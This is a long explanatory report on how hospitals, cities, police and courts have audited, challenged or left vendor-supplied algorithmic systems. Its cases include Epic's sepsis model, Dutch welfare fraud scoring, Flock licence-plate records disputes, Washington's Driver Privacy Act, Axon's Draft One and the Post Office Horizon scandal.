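Many American hospitals keep patient records in software from Epic, a private company that also sells a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals see each patient's score but not the formula behind it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital using only the scores and the patients' records. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between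 December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, about 7%.

The researchers measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They found 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

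At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital first. That may be fair, but it also means a hospital can't rely on the vendor's accuracy figures without testing the model on its own patients.

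The scores could not show why the model did so badly. The health news site STAT later reported that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A model with that input will partly repeat what doctors already suspect. Epic revised the model in 2022.

Michigan could run this test without owning the model because it had a lasting copy of the scores, which it could match with what happened to each patient. If the scores had existed only on the vendor's servers and the vendor had deleted them after 30 days, as in the invented county, the researchers would have had no scores to compare with patient outcomes.

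### Rotterdam's model without the outcomes

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The city built it with the consulting firm Accenture, which promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, according to the Pulitzer Center, a funder of journalism.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries for the code, model files and training data of such systems. Only Rotterdam handed over a model file, after a year of negotiation. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the city had accidentally left that data, without names, in the code behind the charts, where the reporters found it. The public got a full picture of the model only six years after its launch, according to The Markup's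 *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023).

*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes a model made of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people by up to nine questions about their characteristics, and the results add up to a score between 0 and 1. The model used 315 variables, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. The city referred the highest-scoring tenth of recipients for investigation.

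The reporters first compared real groups in the training data. Parents appeared in the highest-scoring tenth almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. The reporters then made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a parent and everyone in the other to a person without children, and scored both. In this test, parents with one child were overrepresented by a factor of only 1.09. Parenthood itself raised the score a little, but most of the gap came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as a past relationship.

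The same method showed that people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to exceed the threshold as people with good Dutch, and women 1.25 times as likely as men. Some of the altered records described implausible people, such as a person over 60 with a small child, so the reporters repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results.

An outsider could have run these tests without seeing inside the model, if the city had agreed to score the edited files and return the results. Full access mattered more for finding causes, because it revealed two facts that a black-box test would have missed. First, age was by far the most important variable and young people scored highest, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. Second, the source code contained a script for checking whether the model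 flagged some groups too often, which the city confirmed it had not used.

Some questions can be answered with only a list of the model's variables. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), a committee convened by the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit gave a reasoned opinion on which of Rotterdam's variables a city may use to select people for review. This legal and ethical judgement did not require running the model.

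Unlike Michigan, the reporters had no data on outcomes. Rotterdam did not disclose which people in the training data had committed fraud, again for privacy reasons. The reporters could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether it wrongly accused them more often. Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it gave up the model.

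### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam developed its own model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. When reporters asked for the documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately. It could not legally release data on individual applicants, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and gave the reporters only totals. Lighthouse Reports published the results in 2025 in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

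The model used 15 variables and left out nationality and gender. To check for bias, the city therefore had to combine the scores with its own records of who the applicants were. For the first version of the model, the results by nationality were:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
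| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The top row can be calculated from scores alone, but the other rows require a caseworker's finding on each application. The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last.

The share of applicants flagged, multiplied by the share of those flags that were wrong, gives the share of all applicants wrongly flagged. For non-Dutch applicants that is 53.0% × 33.3%, or 17.7%. Multiplying the share of applicants with nothing to investigate by the share of them who were flagged must give the same result, so the table implies that about 40% of non-Dutch applications and 53% of Dutch ones gave no reason for investigation. When those shares differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't have equal rates in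 the first, third and fourth rows at once. The city chose to equalize the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of mistaken investigations.

It then retrained the model. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. On test data, the gap between the two groups almost vanished. A city whose vendor held the model could have measured the original gap but would have needed the vendor to try this repair.

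The repair did not last when the city used the new model on live applications between June and August 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but did not find problems at a noticeably better rate than caseworkers had. The city announced in November that it would drop the system. Cor Veenman of TNO, a Dutch research institute, made the general point that an "algorithm with zero bias that delivers no results also fails its purpose" in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), TNO's introduction to a Dutch guide to designing and testing such systems.

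Nobody had found this reversal in the model or its training data, because it appeared only in new cases. Even with full access, the cause remained unclear. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would account for the extra investigations, but found the change in direction harder to explain. The outcomes were also imperfect evidence, since the city admitted that its labels for past cases were open to interpretation.

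Under this arrangement, the reporters had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely matched internal reports. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this kind of remote testing could become a template. The method would be riskier with a vendor, which has more to lose from a bad result than a city that has already dropped its system.

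### Nissewaard's outside supplier

Nissewaard, a municipality near Rotterdam, bought its fraud predictions from Totta Data Lab, a company in Amsterdam. *DPIA Data analyse opsporing misbruik en fraude Participatiewet* (Buis, Schipper and Slavenburg, 2020), a privacy assessment by three of the municipality's staff, describes the process. Each quarter the municipality replaced names with client numbers and sent the data to Totta, which scored it in its own application. Officials then decided whom to investigate. Instead of more than 2,000 routine checks a year, they made 40, and the value of the irregularities they found rose from €60,000 to €75,000.

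The municipality knew its own data and had a description of the model. Totta Data Lab's *Technische documentatie voorspelmodel bijstandsfraude* (2020) says the company trained the model on 75% of past cases and tested it on the other 25%. On average, six of the ten people with the highest predicted risk had a recorded irregularity. Totta's results in practice seem to have been lower. De Ingenieur's *Algorithm predicts welfare fraud*, an article about several municipalities that used the company's algorithm, reports two to five sanctions in each top ten. The figures are not strictly comparable, because not every irregularity leads to a sanction.

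Totta also conceded that users of algorithms like this learn too little about the reasons for a score. In 2020 it added a technique that lists the variables that contributed most to each person's score. Its documentation carried a copyright notice that forbade sharing it with third parties without written permission, which could have delayed an outside reviewer.

In August 2020 the municipality's data protection officer, Marjolein Hoff, approved the system. In Gemeente Nissewaard's *De FG over gebruik algoritmen*, Hoff wrote that the municipality could explain what happened to the data and that nothing in it could lead to unfair results for particular groups. A university ethics team had also reviewed the system and, for the first time in more than 30 reviews, recommended no changes.

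The municipality then asked TNO to identify the risks and evaluate the algorithm technically, according to NL AIC, the Dutch coalition of AI organizations that supported the project. In September 2021, state secretary Dennis Wiersma summarized TNO's conclusions for parliament in the Tweede Kamer's record of written questions, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2021). The program gave different results for the same input, and it was difficult to check whether Totta had met the legal requirements, including those on transparency. The municipality stopped using the algorithm because of these findings.

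A black-box test could have revealed the inconsistent results, since a tester only has to submit the same file twice and compare the scores. But a municipality that receives one list a quarter has no occasion to do that, and neither Hoff's review nor the ethics review caught the problem. One possible cause is the random forest that made up part of the model. This technique builds each decision tree from a random sample of the data, so unless the developer records the random choices, rebuilding the model gives slightly different scores. Only Totta's code and records could confirm that this was the cause.

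Wiersma's summary does not explain why the legal requirements were hard to check. Totta may have withheld the information or never recorded it. The case shows that a buyer without the model can struggle to complete an audit, but it does not show that trade secrecy was the obstacle. Missing information about training data also mattered in a 2020 ruling on police facial recognition in Wales.

### An audit without access in Telangana

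In Telangana, a state in southern India, Amnesty International got less access than TNO did. The state's Samagra Vedika system links records from many government databases to check who is eligible for benefits such as subsidized food. To do this, it must determine whether similar names in different databases belong to the same person. In January 2024, Al Jazeera reported that one family had lost its food card after the system confused a rickshaw puller with a car owner who had a similar name.

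Amnesty spent a year designing an audit of the Telangana system and trying to carry it out. In April 2024 it reported that the audit was incomplete because it could not access the underlying system and the developers and the government had disclosed too little. It published an explanation of the matching technique instead. This explanation can show how a false match might happen, but not how often the system makes one.

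The best figure for wrongful cancellations came from the government's own rechecks. India's Supreme Court had ordered the state to review cancelled food cards, and Al Jazeera reported that at least 7.5% of the cancellations reviewed by July 2022 were wrong. That figure covers the whole process, including mistakes by officials. To find out how many errors came from the software, a tester would need to run it on pairs of records whose true owners were known.

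### What each kind of access reveals

An audit can proceed in steps, and each step needs something more from whoever holds the system.

| The tester has | The tester can find out | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scores and each person's group | How often the system flags each group | Whether the flags were right |
| Outcomes as well, including for people the system did not flag | Missed cases, false alarms and how they differ between groups | Why the errors occur |
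| Permission to run the model on chosen inputs | The effect of changing one characteristic, and whether the same input always gives the same score | Effects of inputs the tester does not know about |
| The list of variables | Whether the model uses doubtful inputs, such as language skills | How much each one matters |
| The training data | Gaps and skewed examples that may explain a bias | How the model performs on current cases |
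| The means to retrain the model | Whether a proposed repair works on past cases | Whether it works on new ones |

Outcomes for people the system did not flag are often the hardest to get. If officials investigate only the ten highest-scoring cases, as in Nissewaard, nobody learns how many cases the model missed. The public body can solve this without the vendor by also investigating a random sample. Rotterdam did so and found irregularities for about 21% of the people it picked at random, compared with about half of the people in its training data.

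Researchers disagree about how much black-box tests can reveal. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need access to a model's inner workings and information about how the developer built it to search thoroughly for failures and explain them. The argument applies most strongly to large general-purpose models, because they accept almost any input and no list of test questions can cover all the ways they might fail. It applies less to a fraud score, because its inputs are fixed and the agency often learns later whether the score was right.

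Full access can also expose false answers from a developer, as in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues. A vendor that knows a request is a test may well answer dishonestly. The risk is smaller when the tester uses scores from ordinary operation, as in Michigan, because the vendor would have to falsify scores that doctors were already using. Stored outputs are therefore useful even to a buyer with the right to test, and a contract can provide for both.

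A tester needs more than past scores to know what will happen after an update. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the reporters had only the version from 2020 and 2021. When they compared its variables with those from 2017 and 2018, 70% were the same. Their results for women or parents might have been different in an earlier year. An auditor reviewing decisions over several years would need every version used, or at least the scores each one produced.

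### Cities that open their models

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how much ownership of a model improves oversight. Lighthouse Reports approached dozens of cities, and Rotterdam was the only one to give it this level of access. The newsroom concluded that Amsterdam was forthcoming because it had already worked hard to make its model fair and transparent. Nissewaard paid for a critical review of its own system. Agencies with worse systems may have refused access or never asked for a review.

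Cities that build models also differ from cities that buy them. Amsterdam had data scientists who could retrain a model and run a reporter's tests, and a legal department that could find a lawful way to share the results. A small municipality that received the same model file might not be able to open it. Michigan similarly had a research hospital's staff and records, and the results from one hospital may not hold for others.

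These cases show that owning a model does not guarantee that anyone will test it. Rotterdam did not use the bias check in its own code, and France's social security agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

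## Lawsuits and inquiries after harm

Reporters and researchers can test a system over months, but a lawsuit or criminal trial usually concerns a particular event. Lawyers must reconstruct what the software did from records that the vendor may hold. Courts can force people to produce evidence, but in the cases below, that evidence was often secret, deleted or never recorded.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

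Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police for using facial recognition cameras near him in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. The police used NeoFace Watch, software from the Japanese company NEC, to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

One of Bridges's arguments concerned the equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider whether their actions may discriminate. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said he could not tell whether the software was biased without details of its training data. NEC's witness said the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but the company kept the details confidential.

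The police reported that an officer had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 66% of alerts for men were false, compared with 82% for women. The officer blamed the difference mainly on watchlist faces that happened to resemble many strangers. The figures could not settle the matter because they covered only people who had triggered an alert. To protect privacy, the police deleted all other faces almost immediately, so nobody knew how many men and women the cameras had scanned. Austin's seven-day deletion rule later caused a similar gap in the data.

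In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the force's use of live facial recognition had been unlawful. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force's data protection assessment was deficient. The force had also breached the equality duty, because it had never tried to check, directly or through independent verification, whether the software was unacceptably biased. The judges thought the secrecy of the software's maker, NEC, might be understandable, but it did not excuse the police from this duty, which they could not delegate.

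The court neither found the software biased nor ordered NEC to disclose anything. A police force can therefore comply without seeing the training data if someone else tests the software properly. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran such tests for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. In 2023 it reported no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at the threshold the police used. At lower thresholds, the software falsely matched Black people more often.

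### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter, which renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023, places microphones around cities. Its software picks out noises that may be gunfire and estimates where they came from, and the company's staff confirm or change the result before the police receive an alert.

In 2020, Chicago police charged Michael Williams with murder over the shooting of a young man riding in his car. Williams said the shot came from another vehicle. The prosecution relied on silent video of the car and a ShotSpotter alert that placed a gunshot nearby. Williams spent almost a year in jail.

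Williams's lawyers found in ShotSpotter's records that the software had first classified the noise as a firework and that an employee had changed this to a gunshot. A later report also gave a different street address. The company denied that anyone had altered evidence, saying that human review was a normal part of the service and that the coordinates had stayed the same.

The lawyers asked the judge to examine whether the method was scientifically reliable. Prosecutors then withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence, and in July 2021 they asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of evidence. As a result, no judge decided whether the sound was a firework or a gunshot.

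Public defenders in Chicago also subpoenaed the company's internal documents. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence that binds a vendor regardless of its contract with the city. The company refused to hand over some of the material, and a Cook County judge held it in contempt in 2022, according to the Chicago Reader. Companies in Illinois sometimes accept a contempt finding in order to immediately appeal a disclosure order, so the refusal does not prove that the documents were damaging. But it delayed the evidence, which harms defendants who are waiting in jail.

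### Secret formulas in Idaho and Houston

Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who received care through Medicaid. When many budgets fell, families asked why, and the state replied that the formula was a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012 (*K.W. v. Armstrong*) and obtained the formula, which was a spreadsheet.

The ACLU's lawyer, Richard Eppink, said the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and built the formula from the rest. The state's own tests had shown differences between regions that it could not explain. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an early order blocking cuts because the state had not explained them adequately. In March 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and that the programme violated due process, the constitutional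 right to fair procedure before the government takes something away. He ordered the state to correct the formula and test it regularly.

Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it planned to dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS would not reveal its algorithms to the teachers or the district, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert had limited access and could not reproduce the scores.

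In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith rejected the teachers' other claims but allowed their due process claim to go to trial. He wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the right remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

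Under this principle, a vendor can keep its secret but may lose the customer's business. This protects the teacher's job but doesn't explain the score. In Idaho, the claimants had the formula, so they could show what was wrong with it and the judge could order specific repairs. An agency that wants to keep using a system after a successful challenge therefore needs enough access to repair it, as well as the right to stop using it.

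### Washington State's dispute over stored images

Washington's Public Records Act covers information that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained". Jose Rodriguez, a tattoo artist in Walla Walla, requested Flock camera data from about 50 agencies in the state. The Spokesman-Review reported that he was worried about privacy and disturbed by how much the cameras collected.

The cities of Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley argued that an image became a public record only when an officer downloaded it, and that searching Flock's system to answer Rodriguez's request would create a new record. Sedro-Woolley's contract weakened this argument because it gave the city title to the footage, as the digital rights group EFF pointed out. Eugene's contract does much the same.

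In Skagit County, Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski ruled against both cities in November 2025. She found that the cities had paid for the images, which served a governmental purpose, according to 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records*. The Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act* (2025) reports that she also rejected an exemption for police intelligence because the images did not relate to any specific investigation.

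A Pierce County judge reached the opposite conclusion in December, ruling that Flock records an agency does not keep are "transitory" and exempt. Under that reading, the public could see only the records police chose to save. In February 2026, Judge Joseph Wilson of Snohomish County agreed with the Skagit ruling in a case against Everett. The Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026) quotes Wilson's reasoning that Everett had chosen where to install the cameras and intended to conduct business there.

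These rulings did not set a statewide rule. *PRA 2025* (2026), written for MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments, explains that a superior court's decision binds only the parties, and even another judge in the same court may decide differently. Cities also had a financial reason to seek a ruling before releasing anything. Rodriguez told Everett that the lawsuit would seek $100 per day for each image, according to The Herald. At that rate, if the requested half-hour had contained 1,000 images, the claim would have grown by $100,000 a day.

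Rodriguez did not get the Skagit images because the two cities had let Flock's system delete them while their lawyers considered the requests. Everett preserved its images, according to Rodriguez's lawyer.

Everett and Arlington made the same argument when they refused to give The Herald the logs of who had searched their networks. They said that Flock held the logs and that the cities had never opened them. Five other cities in the county released theirs. Everett had negotiated the right to disclose whatever the records law required, so its contract with Flock did not force it to refuse. The city relied on its own reading of the law, which allowed it to withhold a log because nobody at the city had read it.

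### The privacy case for withholding

Everett's lawyer, Ramsey Ramerman, warned that a stalker or a suspicious spouse could use records requests to follow someone's car. He also argued that Everett's ban on out-of-state agencies searching its cameras would be useless if anyone could request the images. Wilson asked in reply whether the city could invade everybody's privacy while nobody else had access.

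Requests in Spokane County show that people have sought license-plate camera records to track others. InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license-plate cameras that could aid stalkers* describes an activist who obtained a camera record of a van used to transport immigration detainees, hoping to work out its schedule. A private investigator requested images to find a parent who had fled another state with their children. The county compared requesters' names with its list of people under protective orders, but the law allows anonymous requests. For those, the county planned to contact the car's owner, who could ask a court to block the release.

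The best-known stalking cases involved police, however. InvestigateWest cites a Kansas police chief who tracked an ex-girlfriend and her boyfriend more than 200 times. In November 2026, prosecutors in Washington charged a former officer in a similar case (Dallas, 2026, *Sunnyside officer charged, resigns after allegedly using Flock cameras to stalk woman*). These cases do not refute Ramerman's warning, because public access to the images was new and contested, and an anonymous stalker would be much harder to identify than an officer whose searches are logged.

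EFF proposed a compromise in which people could at least get data collected about themselves, and agencies would redact personal details from other records. This would have helped a driver whose plate was misread, but it would not have been simple to apply to Rodriguez's requests, which covered every car that passed during a half-hour or hour-long period.

### The Driver Privacy Act

Washington's governor signed the Driver Privacy Act on 30 March 2026, and it took effect the same day. The act, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), makes agencies the legal owners of the license-plate data their systems collect. It also exempts that data from public-records requests, except for genuine research without identifying details, so residents generally cannot use those requests to see images their city owns.

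Agencies must keep a log of every search for two years, with the user's name, the time, the purpose and the case number. If the vendor holds the log, the agency must download or otherwise obtain it. The public can still request these logs, with licence plates and other unique identifiers partly redacted. Everett must now hold the logs it once said belonged to Flock, which removes the practical basis for its refusal.

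Other provisions deal with failures in Austin and Mountain View. Each agency must publish yearly counts of plate scans, alerts and successful searches. Vendors may not change the system without the agency's knowledge or consent, including through updates that alter sharing permissions. Sharing with unauthorized parties must be off by default. A vendor that breaks these rules may face a claim under the state's consumer protection law, so a city does not have to rely on its contract alone.

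Investigators may still lack evidence because agencies must delete most plate images within 21 days, unless they need them as evidence or a court order applies. After that, an auditor can learn from the log who searched for a car but may not be able to see what the search returned. A resident who suspects that a camera misread a plate will probably have to sue within those three weeks or persuade the police to save the image.

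The Act also ended the best chance of a binding ruling on vendor-held records. Everett turned its cameras off after Wilson's decision, appealed in March, and restarted the cameras a week after the Act took effect. The Herald's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K* (2026) reports that Wilson withdrew part of the ruling in May because of the new law, and that Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley asked to drop their appeal in June. The City of Everett's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) resolved all of Rodriguez's earlier requests to the city, and the parties agreed to dismiss the appeal.

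The Act's effect on older requests elsewhere is less clear. MRSC's *Closing the Blinds* (2026) concludes that the exemption probably applies to them, because Washington's courts have held that filing a request does not create a permanent right to the records. But a Skagit judge ruled that the two cities still had to fulfil a request made before the Act, according to a campaign site's summary of Cascadia Daily News' *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*. The ruling may have little effect if the images no longer exist.

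The Act covers only plate readers, so a Washington city that rents a different AI service and never opens the service's logs can still try Everett's argument.

### Police reports without a first draft

Axon's Draft One uses a large language model to write a police report from an officer's body-camera audio. The officer edits the text, fills in missing details and signs it. In a 2025 investigation, EFF found that the software did not save the original draft once the officer had copied the text and closed the window.

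A report might state that a suspect threatened an officer when the recording contains no threat. The software may have misheard a word, or the officer may have added the sentence. The recording can show that the report is wrong, but finding out who introduced the error requires the software's first draft. A defence lawyer would want to know, because inventing a threat is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than missing a transcription error.

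An Axon product manager described the deletion as deliberate and said the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Axon's choice has a reasonable defense, since police do not usually keep every rough version of a report they type themselves, and the officer takes responsibility for the final text by signing it. But with Draft One, software writes the draft instead of the officer. It produces many more reports than any officer and may repeat the same kind of mistake in all of them.

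Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided in 2024 not to accept police reports written with AI assistance. One report they had seen mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. They also worried that, without the first draft, nobody could later tell the software's errors from the officer's. California has since passed a law requiring police to keep the first draft.

An ownership clause does not help when the software has deleted a draft, even if the police force is the sole owner of its data, as the Los Angeles police are under their contract with Axon. The buyer would have to require in the contract that drafts be kept, as with the settings log that Mountain View lacked.

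### Fujitsu's audit records and the Post Office

The most serious example of this problem involved Horizon, accounting software without AI that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office. Subpostmasters ran the local branches and had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

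Fujitsu kept a detailed audit record of activity at each branch terminal. The Post Office could request extracts, known as Audit Record Queries, but the contract included only a fixed number a year and Fujitsu could charge for more. Subpostmasters could not request the data themselves, and the Post Office often prosecuted people without obtaining it.

The summaries available to the Post Office could be misleading. In 2013 its analyst Helen Rose examined a dispute at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The usual reports made it look as though the subpostmaster had reversed a payment, but Fujitsu's underlying data showed that the system had reversed it automatically.

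When 555 claimants sued the Post Office, it resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, partly by arguing that it did not control the log. Fujitsu eventually provided it. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Fujitsu's Horizon system had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. For years, Fujitsu's logs of its most powerful user accounts had recorded little more than when someone logged on and off.

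In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. The judges criticized the Post Office for failing to investigate and to disclose evidence about Horizon's reliability. The limit on requests made such failures more likely because further data cost money. It did not cause them by itself, since the Post Office could have paid for more data or declined to prosecute without it. An AI contract that grants a right to logs but charges for each request creates a similar incentive. Staff will probably ration their requests, especially if they already believe the system is accurate.

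### Which disputes reach a court

Courts can order disclosure that a contract forbids. William Freeman asked the police in Boulder, Colorado, for the Flock images of Freeman's own car. The records supervisor first replied that the search would violate the department's policy and its "contractual obligations", and later that the city did not possess the images. According to the Boulder County District Court, the contract allowed searches only to gather evidence for criminal investigations.

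Boulder's lawyer also argued in writing that the contract did not purport to give the city ownership of the data "as against the rest of the world", according to Roberts in *Are Flock camera images of your own vehicle available*. That is a fair description of most ownership clauses, but it is much narrower than the assurance police forces commonly give residents that the city owns its data.

In November 2026, Judge Michael Kotlarczyk rejected the city's reasons for not searching. Roberts (2026) reports in *Judge* that he held that a government body "may not, by contract, evade its statutory obligations". Colorado's law does not include a vendor's contract terms among the grounds for refusing a request. Kotlarczyk also compared searching a database to taking documents from different folders, which answers the claim that a search creates a new record. The case continues, and the ruling does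 not bind other courts. Unless someone saved the images that Freeman requested in December 2025, Flock's 30-day limit erased them long before the judge ruled.

A missing record may also hurt a defendant more than the police. Flock Safety's *Washington Court of Appeals Upholds Automated License Plate Readers as Constitutional* describes *State v. Simonson*, in which a Flock alert helped police find a man charged with possessing a stolen vehicle. Some of the images had been deleted under the 30-day rule. The defence objected, but the court refused to suppress the evidence.

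Few disputes reach a ruling. The civil rights organization Liberty supported Bridges, the ACLU supported the Idaho claimants, and a union supported the Houston teachers. Prosecutors dropped the case against Williams, and both Houston and Everett settled. Published judgments therefore overrepresent people with determined lawyers and disputes that neither side would drop or settle. They can show that a missing log or a secret formula caused harm, but not how often this happens, partly because people who never learn that software influenced a decision have no reason to sue over it.

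Criminal cases are especially likely to end before anyone examines the software, because defendants plead guilty. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village Post Office branch in Hampshire, admitted false accounting after prosecutors agreed to drop a charge of theft. No court considered whether Horizon's figures in her case were reliable until her appeal in 2021.

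## What happened when agencies tried to leave

An agency that no longer trusts a system can still end the contract. Several police forces and cities have tried, but they met obstacles, including fees for the unused years of their contracts and analysis that no other software could read. Data-ownership clauses would have removed few of these obstacles.

### New York and Palantir

By 2012 the New York police were using software from Palantir, the company that now supplies the NHS platform. Detectives used it to connect records from separate databases, such as arrests and licence plate readings. In June 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that the department was cancelling the contract, which cost about $3.5 million a year. The police were moving to Cobalt, a system they had assembled from IBM products and their own software.

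The police still had the records they had fed into Palantir, but they also wanted the analysis their staff had produced with it. If a detective had linked a nickname, a phone number and a car to one suspect, the phone record and the plate reading would still be in the department's databases, but the link between them might exist only in Palantir.

According to BuzzFeed News, the police complained that Palantir had not supplied the full analysis in a standard format that Cobalt could read, despite repeated requests. Palantir said that doing so could expose its intellectual property. Both sides may have had a point, since the links were the detectives' work but the way the software stored and labelled them could reveal how the product was built.

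The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and neither side appears to have explained publicly how the dispute ended. Without seeing the contract's wording on analysis, outsiders can't tell whether Palantir withheld something it had promised or the police asked for something they had never bought. The department left anyway. It could afford to build a replacement before it cancelled, and few other police forces could.

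### Evanston's unused years

Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, paid Flock $48,500 a year for license plate readers. After the state announced in August 2025 that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois cameras, the city switched off all 19 of its cameras and gave notice that the contract would end on 26 September. The contract had three years and $145,500 in payments remaining.

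Flock spokeswoman Holly Beilin told Illinois Times that the company contested Evanston's termination as a breach of contract. If Evanston's contract had the same termination clause as Everett's, the city had to prove a material breach that Flock had failed to fix in time. Evanston cited the state's findings and Flock's admission that it had not set up separate permissions for federal users. Flock could answer that it had already paused its federal pilots, which might count as a fix.

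Beilin also said that police agencies own the data and are responsible if they share it improperly with each other. The ownership clause helped Flock here, because the owner of the data is the obvious party to blame for its misuse. The argument is weaker for the federal pilots, which Flock arranged itself.

The cameras caused a separate dispute. The Evanston RoundTable, a local newspaper, reported that Flock took most of them down in September and then put them back up. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras. Under Flock's standard terms, the company owns the equipment, so a customer who wants it gone has to wait for Flock to remove it.

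Not every city in Illinois wanted to leave. Springfield, the state capital, agreed in 2021 to pay $207,000 a year for 83 cameras, and its police chief praised their results after the audit. The city said it did not share plate data with federal agencies. A city may stay with a vendor because it is satisfied.

### What Flock can keep from Syracuse

In October 2023 Ben Walsh, then mayor of Syracuse, New York, signed a contract that gave Flock a perpetual right to use the city's anonymized data, including to train algorithms. Central Current, a local news site, obtained the contract in 2025 and reported that Flock keeps this right even if the city cancels.

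The mayor's working group on surveillance technology had advised against such a term. In a letter for the group, the city's data chief, Nico Diaz, wrote that the vendor must not use the data "to improve or contribute to the vendor's existing products". The city's policy chief, Greg Loh, maintained that Syracuse had followed this advice because Flock anonymizes the data. His claim is hard to reconcile with the letter, because the contract allows the product improvement that Diaz ruled out.

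Johannes Himmelreich, a Syracuse University professor who sits on the working group, doubted that Flock could anonymize the images reliably. A photograph without a plate number, time or coordinates still shows the street, and people can often work out the location from road signs and buildings. Flock rejected this criticism.

Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, said that if a state redesigned its licence plates, for example, a small team of engineers would consult anonymized data to keep the software from misreading the new ones. This is a sensible purpose, but Beilin listed plate numbers among the details that Flock anonymizes. Engineers presumably need legible characters to fix a reading error, so it is unclear how the two statements can both be true. Haley also said the anonymized data was of little use, in which case Flock would lose little by giving up the perpetual right.

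The licence does not stop Syracuse from leaving Flock, and the police were considering other vendors in late 2025. But even if Flock deleted the city's images, any model already trained on them would retain what it had learned, and the city could not check what Flock had kept. Syracuse had also paid for 26 readers but installed only 13.

### Los Angeles lets an agreement lapse

The Los Angeles police could leave Flock more easily than Evanston could because their main agreement was about to expire, so they did not have to prove a breach or pay for unused years. Percy (2026), in *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections*, gives the expiry date as 11 July 2026, but the inspector general's review puts it in June.

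In *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety*, Smalley reports that the department's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said the department wanted "very clear terms about who owns the data" and what happens to it. The expiring agreement had let Flock use the data for any purpose. Flock called the decision a surprise and said it hoped to clear up "current misconceptions", which it did not specify. It said it had been working with the police on privacy protections, auditing and limits on access.

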